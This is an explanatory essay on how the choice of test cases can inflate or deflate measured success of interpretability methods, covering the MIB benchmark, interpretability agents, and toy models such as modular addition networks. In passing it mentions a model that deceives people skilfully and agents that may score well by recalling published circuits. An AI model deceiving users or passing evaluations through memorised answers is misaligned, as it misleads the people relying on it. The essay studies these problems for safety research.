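# Selection effects in the systems used to validate interpretability methods

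## How are interpretability methods tested, and how can the choice of cases distort the result?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. An automatic training process adjusts these weights until the outputs are good. Engineers design the training process for a language model, but nobody writes the rules that determine the finished model's next word. Interpretability is the attempt to recover some of those rules by looking inside the model. An interpretability method here means any technique that uses a network's weights or internal activity to explain or predict what the network does.

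Much of the interest in interpretability comes from AI safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives one reason: behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one. A method that reads the model's internals might do better, if it works. Researchers test such methods on particular cases, each pairing one model with one behaviour, task, prompt or internal unit. They have mostly chosen cases in which the answer is already known or fairly easy to find, which may make the methods look better than they are.

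### What the methods look at

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, as a candidate for the next position. Given the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a competent model scores "Mary" above "John". Interpretability researchers want to know how the model produces the higher score for "Mary".

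After each layer, the model has a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that is tiny by present standards, has 12 layers, and each layer reads the list and adds to its numbers. Each layer includes 12 attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Without them, the activations at the final "to" couldn't contain any information about Mary.

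A single number in the list seldom has a clear meaning, because individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space of activations, or patterns across the whole list, that each represent one concept. In the apple sentence, a useful feature might be "this name has appeared before". Barez and colleagues say that a feature's strength should predict whether the concept is present, and that changing the feature should change the model's behaviour accordingly.

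One popular way to find features is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a second network, which learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a handful of active features out of a very large stock. An encoder turns the activations *h* into a long list of feature strengths *z*, most of them zero, and a decoder *D* tries to rebuild *h* from *z*. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

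‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term penalises bad reconstruction, the second penalises activating many features strongly, and λ sets the balance between them. Training doesn't specify which concepts the features should represent, so a person or another model has to name them afterwards, usually by reading the passages that activate each one most.

A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a task. They usually look for one with activation patching. They run the model on the apple sentence and record the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John". They then run it on a sentence with other names, copy one attention head's activations from that run into the first, and measure the gap again. If the gap shrinks sharply, that head was carrying information used in the task.

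The logit lens is simpler. A model uses a fixed matrix to convert its final activations into word scores, and the logit lens applies that matrix to the activations of a middle layer. This gives a rough picture of what the model would predict if it stopped there, so researchers can look for the layer at which the score for "Mary" overtakes the score for "John". The picture is rough because middle layers need not store information in the same format as the final layer.

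An activation oracle, finally, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A researcher could feed it the activations at the final "to" and ask, in plain English, who is about to get the apple. But the oracle may reconstruct the original sentence from the activations and answer from that, as any reader could. Its answer would then reveal nothing about how the first model reached its own. Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found such shortcuts to be severe and widespread.

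### Why the answers are hard to check

The apple sentence is a variant of the best-known test case in the field. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 small completes such sentences, a task they called indirect object identification. They generated the sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 examples, the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. By patching backwards from the output, one step at a time, they arrived at a circuit of 26 attention heads that roughly finds all the names so far, drops any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left.

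This was a considerable achievement at a time when few circuits were well understood. Nanda, in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, called it "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model". But the answer was incomplete. The circuit failed the hardest of Wang and colleagues' own tests. They also left the role of the MLP blocks, the network's other main components, for later work, although the model could not do the task at all when they disabled every MLP block after the first.

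An instrument is ordinarily checked against something whose value is already known. Checking an interpretability method this way requires independent knowledge of the network's mechanism, which researchers call ground truth. Ground truth is usually missing for trained networks, because people use these methods to find mechanisms they don't already know. Without it, it is hard to tell whether a plausible explanation is correct. Barez and colleagues describe a case involving small networks, far simpler than any commercial language model, that were trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. One team published an explanation of the algorithm the networks had learned. A second team argued that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another. A third then showed that both were incomplete and offered a broader account that included them.

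Researchers often test interpretability methods on systems where ground truth is available. Some set a network's weights by hand, or compile a short program into them, so they know the mechanism. Some train a small network on a simple artificial task, called a toy model, in the hope of analysing it completely. Others train a language model to show a known behaviour and check whether a method can find it, though the way the behaviour is planted may affect how easy it is to detect. Wang and colleagues instead studied a behaviour that an ordinary model had learned in ordinary training, but they picked a task for which a person can guess the algorithm in advance, and gave that as a reason for picking it.

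### The streetlight effect

The streetlight effect is the habit of looking where looking is easiest. The name comes from an old joke in which a policeman finds a drunk searching for his keys under a streetlight. The drunk says he lost them in the park, but he is searching under the streetlight because that is where the light is. The philosopher Abraham Kaplan wrote about this habit in 1964 as "the principle of the drunkard's search".

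*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) says that researchers who look for circuits have deliberately selected tasks that are simple to define and study, which gives a misleading impression of how hard it would be to do the same for an arbitrary task. Attempts on arbitrary circuits have been less successful. The review describes the highest standard of evaluation as a fair comparison with rival methods on real-world tasks that nobody has cherry-picked, and says that evaluations on such tasks remain "relatively uncommon". Another review, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), also warns that the field's narrow scope may produce "cherry-picked" achievements. Nearly two years after Sharkey and colleagues, the survey by Barez and colleagues still lists cherry-picking among the problems with current evaluation. These are judgements by people who know the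 literature well, not measurements of the bias.

Unlike the drunk in the joke, who searches under the light although he knows his keys are in the park, a researcher who studies easy cases may learn something that also holds for hard ones. Early work in most sciences has to start with manageable cases. The mistake is to assume that a method's success rate on easy cases also applies to hard ones.

### The selection effect, with numbers

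The target population is all the cases a conclusion is meant to cover. The included cases are the ones somebody tested, and the excluded cases are the rest. A selection effect is a difference, caused by how people chose the cases, between the results on the included cases and the results over the whole target population.

The arithmetic is short. Let *p* be the included share of the target population. Then

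mean score = *p* × (included mean) + (1 − *p*) × (excluded mean)

If a study reports the included mean as though it were the mean for everything, it overstates the truth by the difference between the two, which simplifies to

overstatement = (1 − *p*) × (included mean − excluded mean)

In a hypothetical target population of 1,000 cases, researchers test 100, so *p* = 0.1, and the method succeeds on 80, a rate of 0.8. It would have succeeded on 180 of the 900 untested cases, a rate of 0.2. The true rate is therefore 260 in 1,000, or 0.26, and the reported rate overstates it by 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.54.

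Suppose the researchers test twice as many cases, 200, chosen in the same way, and the method succeeds on 160. The reported rate is still 0.8, and the true rate is still 0.26 because the population has not changed. Adding cases of the same kind makes the included mean more precise but no more representative. A small sample causes no systematic bias if it is chosen at random, because the expected gap between included and excluded cases is zero, however small *p* is.

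In real research *p* is tiny, because there are so many models, behaviours and prompts. The factor (1 − *p*) is then close to 1, so the overstatement is nearly equal to the gap. Calculating the overstatement therefore requires estimating the excluded mean, the only quantity in the formula that nobody has measured.

The formula also shows that a set of cases can be biased only relative to the population it is taken to represent. A rate of 0.8 measured on two-name sentences from a few templates may be accurate for sentences from those templates. It can be an overstatement only if someone reads it as the rate for language models in general.

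### Where selection enters

Selection can enter when researchers choose the model, the task or behaviour, and the prompt or internal unit to examine and show, and when they or their editors decide what to publish. These choices compound. If researchers keep the easier half of the models, then the easier half of the tasks, then the easier half of the prompts, they are left with the most favourable eighth of the possible cases.

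Practical limits drive much of the choice of model. Researchers need access to the weights, and the finer-grained methods require a lot of compute. Barez and colleagues report that training cross-layer transcoders, relatives of the SAE that span several layers, can take thousands of GPU-hours for a model of nine billion parameters. *Unboxing the Black Box* describes the field's methods as "largely limited to small or simplified models". Researchers would have to test whether small models are also easier to interpret. GPT-2 small was not altogether easy, because Wang and colleagues found backup heads in it that copied the right name only after they had disabled the heads that normally do so, which complicates any search for the full mechanism.

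Convenience affects the choice of tasks more directly. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reuses the Mary-and-John task. The stated reasons are that the right answer is a single token and so easy to score, the templates vary in controlled ways, and there is a literature to compare results with. These are good reasons, but most behaviour lacks these properties. Barez and colleagues note that most circuit-discovery methods explain the choice of one particular token, and that behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains difficult to explain. The task is also a narrow test of identifying indirect objects in English. In "Alice told Bob that Charlie was cold and that Charlie had no coat, so Bob gave a coat to", the coat should go to Charlie, but a procedure that drops every repeated name would choose Alice.

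A famous task has a further drawback because newer models have been trained on descriptions of it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), a study of AI systems that carry out interpretability research, reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the Mary-and-John circuit, lists its main types of head and cites the published work (which it wrongly credits to Anthropic; most of the authors were at Redwood Research). If a system like that "rediscovers" the circuit, its success may come more from recalling the published work than from its research method.

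The choice of prompt can matter even within one task. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) compares sentences that open "When Mary and John" with ones that open "When John and Mary". The correct answer is "Mary" in both cases, and GPT-2 small gets both right. But when "Mary" comes second, the model uses a feature that marks a name directly after "and". It can't use that feature to identify "Mary" when "Mary" comes first, so part of the mechanism must differ. Earlier work had not distinguished the two cases. Averaging over prompts can hide such differences. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit may approximate a model well on average over a task but poorly on individual examples.

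The choice of cases can also distort studies of a model's internal units. In one experiment that Sharkey and colleagues describe, people read the passages that most strongly activated a given direction in BERT, an older language model, and tried to say what the direction meant. Their answers differed dramatically depending on which collection of text supplied the passages. A subtler problem arises when researchers try an intervention at several layers and then study the layer where it had the largest effect. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which proposes a standard of evidence for claims about how models explain their own answers, points out that this biases any later test at that layer. It recommends fixing the criterion for choosing the layer before looking at any outcome.

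The final stage of selection is publication. Barez and colleagues complain that existing work often presents carefully selected examples, or capabilities on which a method does well, and may leave out negative results, failures and any statement of coverage. Write-ups of circuits have a milder form of this problem. Researchers typically go through several rounds of guessing and testing before they are satisfied, and Sharkey and colleagues observe that papers rarely make those rounds explicit. Readers therefore cannot tell how many attempts came before the final description.

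### Careful selection, and selection that hurts a method

Selection effects can arise even in careful, open work. The main analysis in *What Would Falsify It?* uses a single kind of cue, an appeal to authority placed in the prompt. The paper says this cue was chosen because it had the strongest and cleanest effect on the models' answers during development. With this choice, the experimenters knew what the cue was and that it drove the answer. The paper also warns that a bias learned in training might be weaker, more spread out across components, or stored in a form that its tests would miss. Disclosing this doesn't remove the selection effect, but readers then know in which direction it may distort the result.

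Selection can also make a method look worse than it is, because the formula allows the included mean to be the smaller one. If a method succeeds on 0.2 of the tested cases and would succeed on 0.8 of the others, then with *p* = 0.1 its true rate is 0.74, and the test understates it by 0.54. This may happen to SAEs. Barez and colleagues write that researchers designed SAEs for exploration, where the aim is to find out what features a model has. For a concept the researcher can already name, they consider supervised methods, which learn from labelled examples, more direct. But named concepts with labelled examples also make a test easy to score. A benchmark built from such concepts would compare SAEs with their strongest alternatives on the task those alternatives suit, and a poor result would be weak evidence of how well SAEs find concepts that nobody had thought to label.

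## Which tasks and models enter the benchmarks, and what is left out?

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues' Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*, 2025) compares many kinds of interpretability method on the same models and tasks. They note that earlier papers tended to try a new method on one or two tasks in one or two models. MIB also tests SAEs on concepts that researchers can already name, which may be a poor way to test SAEs. *MIB* explains most of its rules, so a reader can see how each sensible rule narrows the set of cases.

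MIB has four tasks: the Mary-and-John task, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions that contain their own answers, and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of grade-school science questions with an Easy and a Challenge part. One of the multiple-choice questions, for example, is "A box is brown. What color is a box?" with four colours to choose from. The models are Llama-3.1 8B from Meta, Gemma-2 2B from Google, Qwen-2.5 0.5B from Alibaba, and GPT-2 small. The sizes in the names are in billions of parameters, and GPT-2 small has about 0.12 billion. All four are small and old by the standards of 2026, and Mueller and colleagues concede that any such set will be incomplete.

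### How MIB scores a method

MIB has two tracks. The circuit track measures how well a method finds the components and connections that matter for a task. Every prompt comes with a counterfactual, a second prompt that differs from it in a controlled way. For the box question, the counterfactual might list brown third instead of fourth, which changes the right answer from D to C. To test a circuit, the evaluators leave it alone and replace the activations of everything outside it with those from the counterfactual prompt. If the circuit contains what matters, the model should still answer D.

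Let *m* be the amount by which the model scores D above C. The faithfulness of a circuit is then

*f* = [*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)] / [*m*(full model) − *m*(nothing)]

where *m*(nothing) is the gap when every component takes its counterfactual value. With invented numbers, suppose that the full model puts D ahead by 4, that replacing everything puts C ahead by 4, and that a circuit with 5% of the connections keeps D ahead by 3.2. Then *f* = (3.2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.9, so the circuit accounts for 90% of the difference.

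A larger circuit usually gets a higher *f*, so the evaluators don't judge a method by one circuit. They measure *f* at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and summarise the resulting curve in two ways. With *k* as the share of connections in the circuit, and both integrals running from 0 to 1,

CPR = ∫ *f*(*k*) d*k*  and  CMD = ∫ |1 − *f*(*k*)| d*k*

CPR is higher for circuits that push the model towards the right answer, even if they push harder than the full model does. CMD penalises departures from the full model in either direction. A perfect CMD is 0, and circuits picked at random score about 0.7.

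The causal-variable track starts from a short algorithm that the model might be following. For addition, this is the school method, in which 17 + 25 requires carrying a one and 30 + 47 does not. A method has to identify where in the activations the model stores the carry. The evaluators copy that part of the activations from the run on 30 + 47 into the run on 17 + 25. If the location is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of swaps after which the model's answer matches the algorithm's answer under the same swap.

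### The entry rules

Mueller and colleagues want a model to be generally good at a task, on the counterfactuals as well as the original prompts, before anyone analyses how the model does it. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, a report on a public competition that used MIB, set the threshold at 75% accuracy and say that they kept to it. This requirement makes sense because a model that does poorly may have little mechanism to analyse. GPT-2 small, for example, picks the right one of four letters in the multiple-choice task 30% of the time, against 25% for blind guessing, so there is hardly any question-answering mechanism to find. Also, if a model responds almost identically to a prompt and its counterfactual, the denominator of *f* is close to zero and the ratio means very little.

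This rule removes errors. The causal-variable track is stricter still, because its evaluators also discard each prompt on which the model gets the original or a counterfactual wrong. But someone who wants to know why a model gave dangerous medical advice needs an explanation of a wrong answer. Mueller and colleagues mention explaining failures as a possible extension. The rule doesn't exclude misbehaviour that a model carries out skilfully, since a model that deceives people well is good at the task in the relevant sense. The other rules are more likely to exclude such behaviour.

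Some names and models are left out because of how the models split text into tokens. Mueller and colleagues checked that every name in the Mary-and-John sentences is a single token in all the models, so they had to drop names that any model splits. Using single-token names keeps positions aligned when they copy activations from one prompt to another, and it lets them compare two names by comparing two scores. Tokens matter even more in arithmetic, where the circuit track leaves out both Gemma and Qwen because they split 91 into two tokens, 9 and 1.

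The benchmarks require short answers because of the same scoring method. In both question-answering tasks the answer is one letter, and the subtraction problems have only positive results so that the answer can be one token where possible. An exact comparison is easy to make and shows clearly whether the model was right. But an essay or a long chain of reasoning has no single position at which to measure *m*, and two good essays may share very few words. The benchmarks therefore exclude long free-form answers, even when the model writes them well.

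The matched counterfactual does the most to shape the task, and Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that it largely defines the task. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, make the same point about the Mary-and-John task, where different heads can look necessary depending on whether the counterfactual swaps the names or alters the template. A matched counterfactual gives components only values that they would really take on some input, and the difference between the prompts isolates one thing to look for. But much behaviour has no obvious counterfactual. It is unclear, for example, which minimal change to a long conversation would remove a model's flattery and leave everything else as it was.

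ARC shows how this rule can strip much of the content from a task that formally passes it. One of its questions is how a tiger gets its stripes. The science questions share no common template, so Mueller and colleagues could not swap one subject for another as they did in the box questions. They changed only the order of the options and the labels, such as 1 to 4 in place of A to D. The stripes come from the tiger's parents in both versions. If a component stores this fact in the same way both times, swapping it makes no difference, so the test can't detect it. The algorithm in the causal-variable track likewise begins once the model has worked out which option is right. To a large extent, then, the test measures how the model finds the right label and leaves out the biology that makes ARC harder than the box questions.

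The prompts are also zero-shot, meaning they contain no solved examples. Mueller and colleagues consider learning from examples in the prompt worth studying, but hard to separate from the task itself. Without such examples, the benchmark leaves out whatever a model does by picking up a pattern from its context. Some weaker models may also fall below the accuracy bar when they could have managed the format after seeing a few examples.

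The causal-variable track also requires somebody to have an algorithm in mind already, so it excludes behaviour that nobody has a theory about. Mueller and colleagues list this requirement among the track's limitations. They mostly chose algorithms for which earlier work had found some evidence, and for the Mary-and-John task they ran their baselines only on four attention heads in GPT-2 small that Wang and colleagues had identified.

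### Which combinations count

Arithmetic and ARC each have two parts, which brings the number of tasks to six, and four models give 24 combinations of model and task. The table shows the models' accuracy as Mueller and colleagues measured it. C marks the combinations they scored in the circuit track, and V marks those they scored in the causal-variable track.

| Model | Mary and John | Multiple choice | Addition | Subtraction | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge |
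|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.71 C | 0.92 C V | 0.96 C V | 0.88 C | 0.93 C V | 0.79 C |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.83 C | 1.00 C V | 0.65 V | 0.43 | 0.79 C V | 0.59 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.99 C | 1.00 C V | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.92 C V | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Eleven of the 24 task-model pairs reach 75% accuracy. The circuit track covers those eleven and one more, Llama on the Mary-and-John task. Llama is the largest of the four models but has the lowest accuracy on this task. Its most likely next word is the right name in 71% of the sentences, though it is right every time if the choice is only between the two names. Including this case is reasonable because *m* also compares just two candidates, but the score then ignores whatever led Llama to prefer some other word in the remaining 29%.

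The causal-variable track covers eight of the 24, including Gemma on addition, which scores 0.65, below the 75% bar. It also includes a task from RAVEL, an older benchmark, in which the model names a city's country, continent or language. Llama gets 66.5% of these right and Gemma 70.5%. Mueller and colleagues call that good performance given the number of possible countries and languages, and they discard the examples the models get wrong. So the 75% rule describes the circuit track well but the causal-variable track only loosely.

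The twelve task-model combinations in the circuit track have an average accuracy of 0.89, and the other twelve average 0.32. If the target population were all 24, *p* would be 0.5, and the overstatement would be half the gap between a method's scores on the two halves. That gap can't be calculated from the table, which records only how well the models do. For GPT-2 small on science questions, it is hard to say what would count as success for a method. The accuracy rule isn't a problem for a reader who takes MIB as evidence only about tasks that models perform well.

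High accuracy can also depend on how the answer options are labeled. Qwen gets every box question right when the options are labeled A to D, but its accuracy falls to 0.52 when the labels are random letters such as E, Z, F and L. Under the 75% rule, it would pass with the A to D labels but not with the random ones.

### Did the choice of tasks flatter the methods?

Mueller and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They chose the Mary-and-John task and arithmetic because researchers had studied them extensively. They added multiple choice and ARC, which researchers had studied less, because they worried that a field that keeps returning to the same tasks may get better only at those tasks. They also keep a private test set, whose Mary-and-John sentences use names and objects that don't appear in the public training or test data.

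This design allows a rough comparison between well-studied and less-studied tasks, though Mueller and colleagues don't draw it themselves. The best circuit method overall was a variant of edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once instead of patching them one by one. On Llama, its CMD was 0.01 for the Mary-and-John task and 0.00 for arithmetic. For the less-studied tasks, it was 0.14 on multiple choice, 0.11 on ARC Easy and 0.22 on ARC Challenge. Random circuits scored about 0.74 throughout, so the method works on all five tasks, but it is much closer to perfect on the two that the field already knew.

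That is what one would expect if familiar tasks make circuit methods look better than they are, but there are other explanations. The familiar tasks have short prompts built from templates, and the multiple-choice task has only 110 training prompts, against 10,000 for the Mary and John task. The pattern also reverses in the causal-variable track. The strongest method there, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns directions in activation space using the proposed algorithm as supervision. At its best layer in Llama, DAS found the variable for the answer letter in 99% of swaps on ARC Easy and 100% on multiple choice. For the carry in addition, the figure was 65%, and in Gemma the results were at chance.

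Llama gets 96% of the additions right, so a method can score low even on a model that does the task well. Mueller and colleagues say that the models may contain no carry variable, or may store it in a form that their methods can't separate out. A low score can therefore be evidence against the proposed algorithm as easily as against the method.

MIB's best-known negative result concerns SAEs. DAS mostly beat them, which is unsurprising because DAS is trained with supervision. The comparison with ordinary neurons, the single numbers in the activation list, is more informative. Mueller and colleagues used the same supervised procedure to select relevant neurons and SAE features, and the SAE features still did no better. For the answer letter in Gemma on ARC Easy, the average over layers was 82% with neurons and 70% with SAE features. The SAEs may have been at a disadvantage because the part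 of the activations that an SAE fails to rebuild keeps its original value during a swap. Even so, a benchmark whose easy, familiar cases had been rigged in favour of fashionable methods would be unlikely to produce this result. The comparison covered only concepts that researchers had named beforehand.

### The rules of other benchmarks

MIB is broader than most related benchmarks. Mueller and colleagues say that RAVEL and CausalGym compare methods in narrower domains and that SAEBench accepts only SAEs. InterpBench consists of models that researchers trained to implement hand-designed circuits, so the correct circuit is known, but the tasks are relatively simple.

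Sheng and Fu also restrict the task, by generating small logic problems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and training models to give the next step. Each problem follows fixed rules, while the names and irrelevant premises vary at random. They argue that in ordinary language it is hard to tell whether two circuits differ because the mechanism differs or because of some surface cue. Their results also show that a controlled task doesn't remove every ambiguity in comparing circuits. An ordinary model and one in which 75% of the weights were zero seemed to share most of their important attention heads, but the overlap fell sharply once Sheng and Fu broke ties between equally ranked heads at random.

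| Benchmark | What gets in | What stays out |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, as used in MIB | The country, continent and language of cities, where the model answers correctly | Facts the model gets wrong, and knowledge that doesn't fit into a short answer |
| CausalGym | Linguistic tasks | Other kinds of task |
| SAEBench | SAEs | Other kinds of method |
| InterpBench | Models trained to follow a hand-designed circuit | Mechanisms that arise in ordinary training |
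| Sheng and Fu's proof benchmark | Nine kinds of proof step with one exact answer | Ordinary language, and problems with several good answers |

These benchmarks leave out some of the same cases. For example, neither MIB nor any of the task benchmarks in the table would include a model's long answer to an open question if nobody had guessed why the model gave it. Combining results from several benchmarks may therefore do little to broaden the evidence.

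### When everybody uses the same tasks

A famous task can become less informative even if it doesn't change. People who develop a circuit method will probably try it on the Mary-and-John sentences, adjust it, and try again. Versions that do badly may never be published. After some years, the surviving methods are those that suit this kind of sentence. A private test set with new names gives some protection against fitting a method to particular words, but not against fitting it to the sentence structure, which stays the same.

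In the competition that Arad and colleagues describe, three teams entered eight circuit methods. The entries that combined several methods have scores only for the two smallest models, Qwen and GPT-2 small, and none for Gemma or Llama. Another entry improved how connections are selected for a circuit. Its CMD on the Mary-and-John task was between 0.01 and 0.04 in all four models, but on multiple choice in Llama it was 0.45, worse than a simple baseline's 0.09, though the entry did beat that baseline on CPR. Arad and colleagues judge the submissions to be better than or comparable to the strongest baselines, which is fair for most of the model and task combinations that have scores.

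Memorisation adds a problem when a language model does the interpreting. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* describes an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025. The agent received 20 prompts for a task and a list of the components in a circuit that people had already found. It had to work out what each component does, using the logit lens, activation patching and attention patterns. GPT-5 then matched the agent's explanations with those that human researchers had published.

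This way of scoring also limits which tasks can be included, because somebody must already have published a detailed explanation of each one. The researchers used six such cases. Two are the Mary-and-John task, in GPT-2 small and in Pythia-160M, another small model. Four of the six use a version of GPT-2, and the largest model is LLaMA-7B. The agent seldom matched the published explanations fully but came fairly close, as did a simpler system that received a fixed batch of results and could not run its own experiments.

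When the researchers asked directly, both Claude and GPT-5 could recite the Mary-and-John circuit, including the layer and number of each head. Claude's ordinary work on the task had not revealed this, since it never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the published terminology, and still made mistakes. On a task that involved tracking which object is in which box, Claude did not report knowing the published circuit, but it could guess a similar algorithm. Because only a few behaviours have published explanations, and most of those are simple, an educated guess can come close to the published one.

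To find out how much the agent relied on its memory, the researchers gradually replaced its experimental results with scrambled ones. If it had only been reciting from memory, bad data should have made little difference. Its accuracy held up until about 70% of the results were scrambled and then dropped substantially, so memory alone can't explain its performance. The steady accuracy below 70% is harder to interpret, because the agent may have fallen back on what it remembered or recovered the pattern from the noisy data.

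The published explanations can also be wrong. Earlier work had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently support this label. The researchers checked the head on 150 passages from the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text, and found that the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that described the head more accurately could score lower for disagreeing with the published explanation.

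As a partial remedy, the researchers tried a score that needs no published explanation. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output, so a good explanation should group heads that can be swapped. On the Mary-and-John task, the score agreed well with the published groupings in GPT-2 small (rank correlation 0.74) but not in Pythia-160M (0.03). The method could in principle be applied to tasks that nobody has explained yet, but it still requires a circuit to start from, and the researchers have so far tried it only on published circuits.

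## Do results from toy models carry over to trained language models?

Researchers can be more certain of how a network works when they built it themselves, or when it is small enough to examine completely, than when they rely on a published explanation of a trained model. But each of these networks lacks some property of ordinary language models, and that property may be what makes ordinary models hard to interpret.

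### Where the known answers come from

The surest way to know a network's mechanism is to write it into the weights. *Tracr* (Lindner et al., 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into transformers, the type of network behind most language models. One of these programs calculates, at every position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input "x a c x", the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, an MLP block marks each token with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 if it isn't, and an attention head then averages the marks up to the current position. The compiler also gives each variable its own directions in the activations, so the variables can't interfere with one another.

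Ordinary models appear to store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Compiled networks have no superposition, and most of their weights are zero. Lindner and colleagues introduced some overlap by compressing compiled networks into fewer dimensions. But *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that components made up entirely of zeros remain zero after this compression. It also argues that networks this unrealistic are unsuitable for tuning circuit-finding methods.

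Gupta and colleagues' own benchmark contains 86 networks trained to adopt a chosen circuit. They first assign each variable in a program to a component of the network. During training, they copy a variable's value from one run of the program into another and do the same with the matching component's activations in the network. They penalise the network if its output then differs from the program's. An earlier version of this procedure let the other components affect the output, so they also swap activations in those components and penalise any resulting change.

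The weights of InterpBench networks look much more like those of ordinarily trained networks than Tracr's do. However, Gupta and colleagues compared them with small networks trained on the same simple tasks, not with language models. Each InterpBench network performs only one task, so no component has to serve several tasks, and there are too few features for superposition to appear. For that reason, Gupta and colleagues left SAEs out of their tests.

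In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The researchers did not choose the models' mechanisms and so do not know them in advance, but some circuits are small enough to check connection by connection. One circuit, with nine connections, determines whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening mark, another registers which kind it is, and an attention head finds the mark and copies its kind to the end of the string.

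Across 20 hand-written tasks, each a choice between two continuations, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one with ordinary, mostly nonzero weights) that predicted code equally well. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits "for their apparent simplicity" and spent about a day interpreting each by hand. They doubt that anyone could easily have traced two of the three without data from the task. The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult.

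*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, which isn't true of dense models. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to build interpretable models, but it also means that results from testing an interpretability method on sparse models may not carry over to dense ones, whose weights are harder to interpret.

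Still, one result did carry over. A sparse model estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a bracket signal over the whole context. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. It did, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The dense models may have used a different mechanism, but the explanation of the sparse model had correctly predicted a failure in ordinary, though small, models.

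### Modular addition

A network trained on a single artificial task can have so few possible inputs that researchers can test all of them. The best-known case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 gives 7, and there are only 12,769 pairs of numbers to add. This kind of toy model also doesn't need its components for any other task. But researchers still have to infer the mechanism by analyzing the trained network, so the "known" answer is only as reliable as their analysis.

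The first detailed analysis came from a team led by Neel Nanda. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, restate the algorithm, which others later called the Clock. Let *w* = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*. To add *a* and *b*, the network does the following:

1. It turns the numbers into points on a circle, (cos *wa*, sin *wa*) and (cos *wb*, sin *wb*).
2. It multiplies the coordinates so as to add the angles. For example, cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*.
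3. It gives each possible answer *c* a score proportional to cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is highest when *c* is the right answer.

With only one value of *k*, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. The network therefore adds up the scores from several values. The right answer gets the maximum score for every value, while the wrong ones mostly don't.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) then described a rival algorithm for the same task. The Pizza algorithm starts with the same two points but averages them, which gives a point inside the circle:

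cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

The direction of this point depends on half the sum, so the network's MLP block doubles the angle. The score for *c* becomes

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

The first factor is the same for every *c*, so the right answer still scores highest. But the factor shrinks when *a* and *b* are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, which doesn't happen with the Clock. Two networks can thus give identical answers by different algorithms and differ only in how far the top answer outscores the rest. *The Clock and the Pizza* suggests that a network might learn the Pizza instead because it needs absolute values, which are easy for the network's layers to compute, whereas the Clock needs multiplication.

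Both accounts have since changed. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that earlier researchers had confirmed the doubling of the angle only by running every input, without explaining how the MLP block does it. It proposes that the block uses a form of numerical integration. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. With the exact theorem, you can identify a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, each group of neurons similarly narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and the groups together single out one.

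So even this very simple case has no single description to test a method against. A method that found the Pizza algorithm would have failed a test based on the Clock algorithm, even though the two algorithms match at the more abstract level.

### One network or fifty

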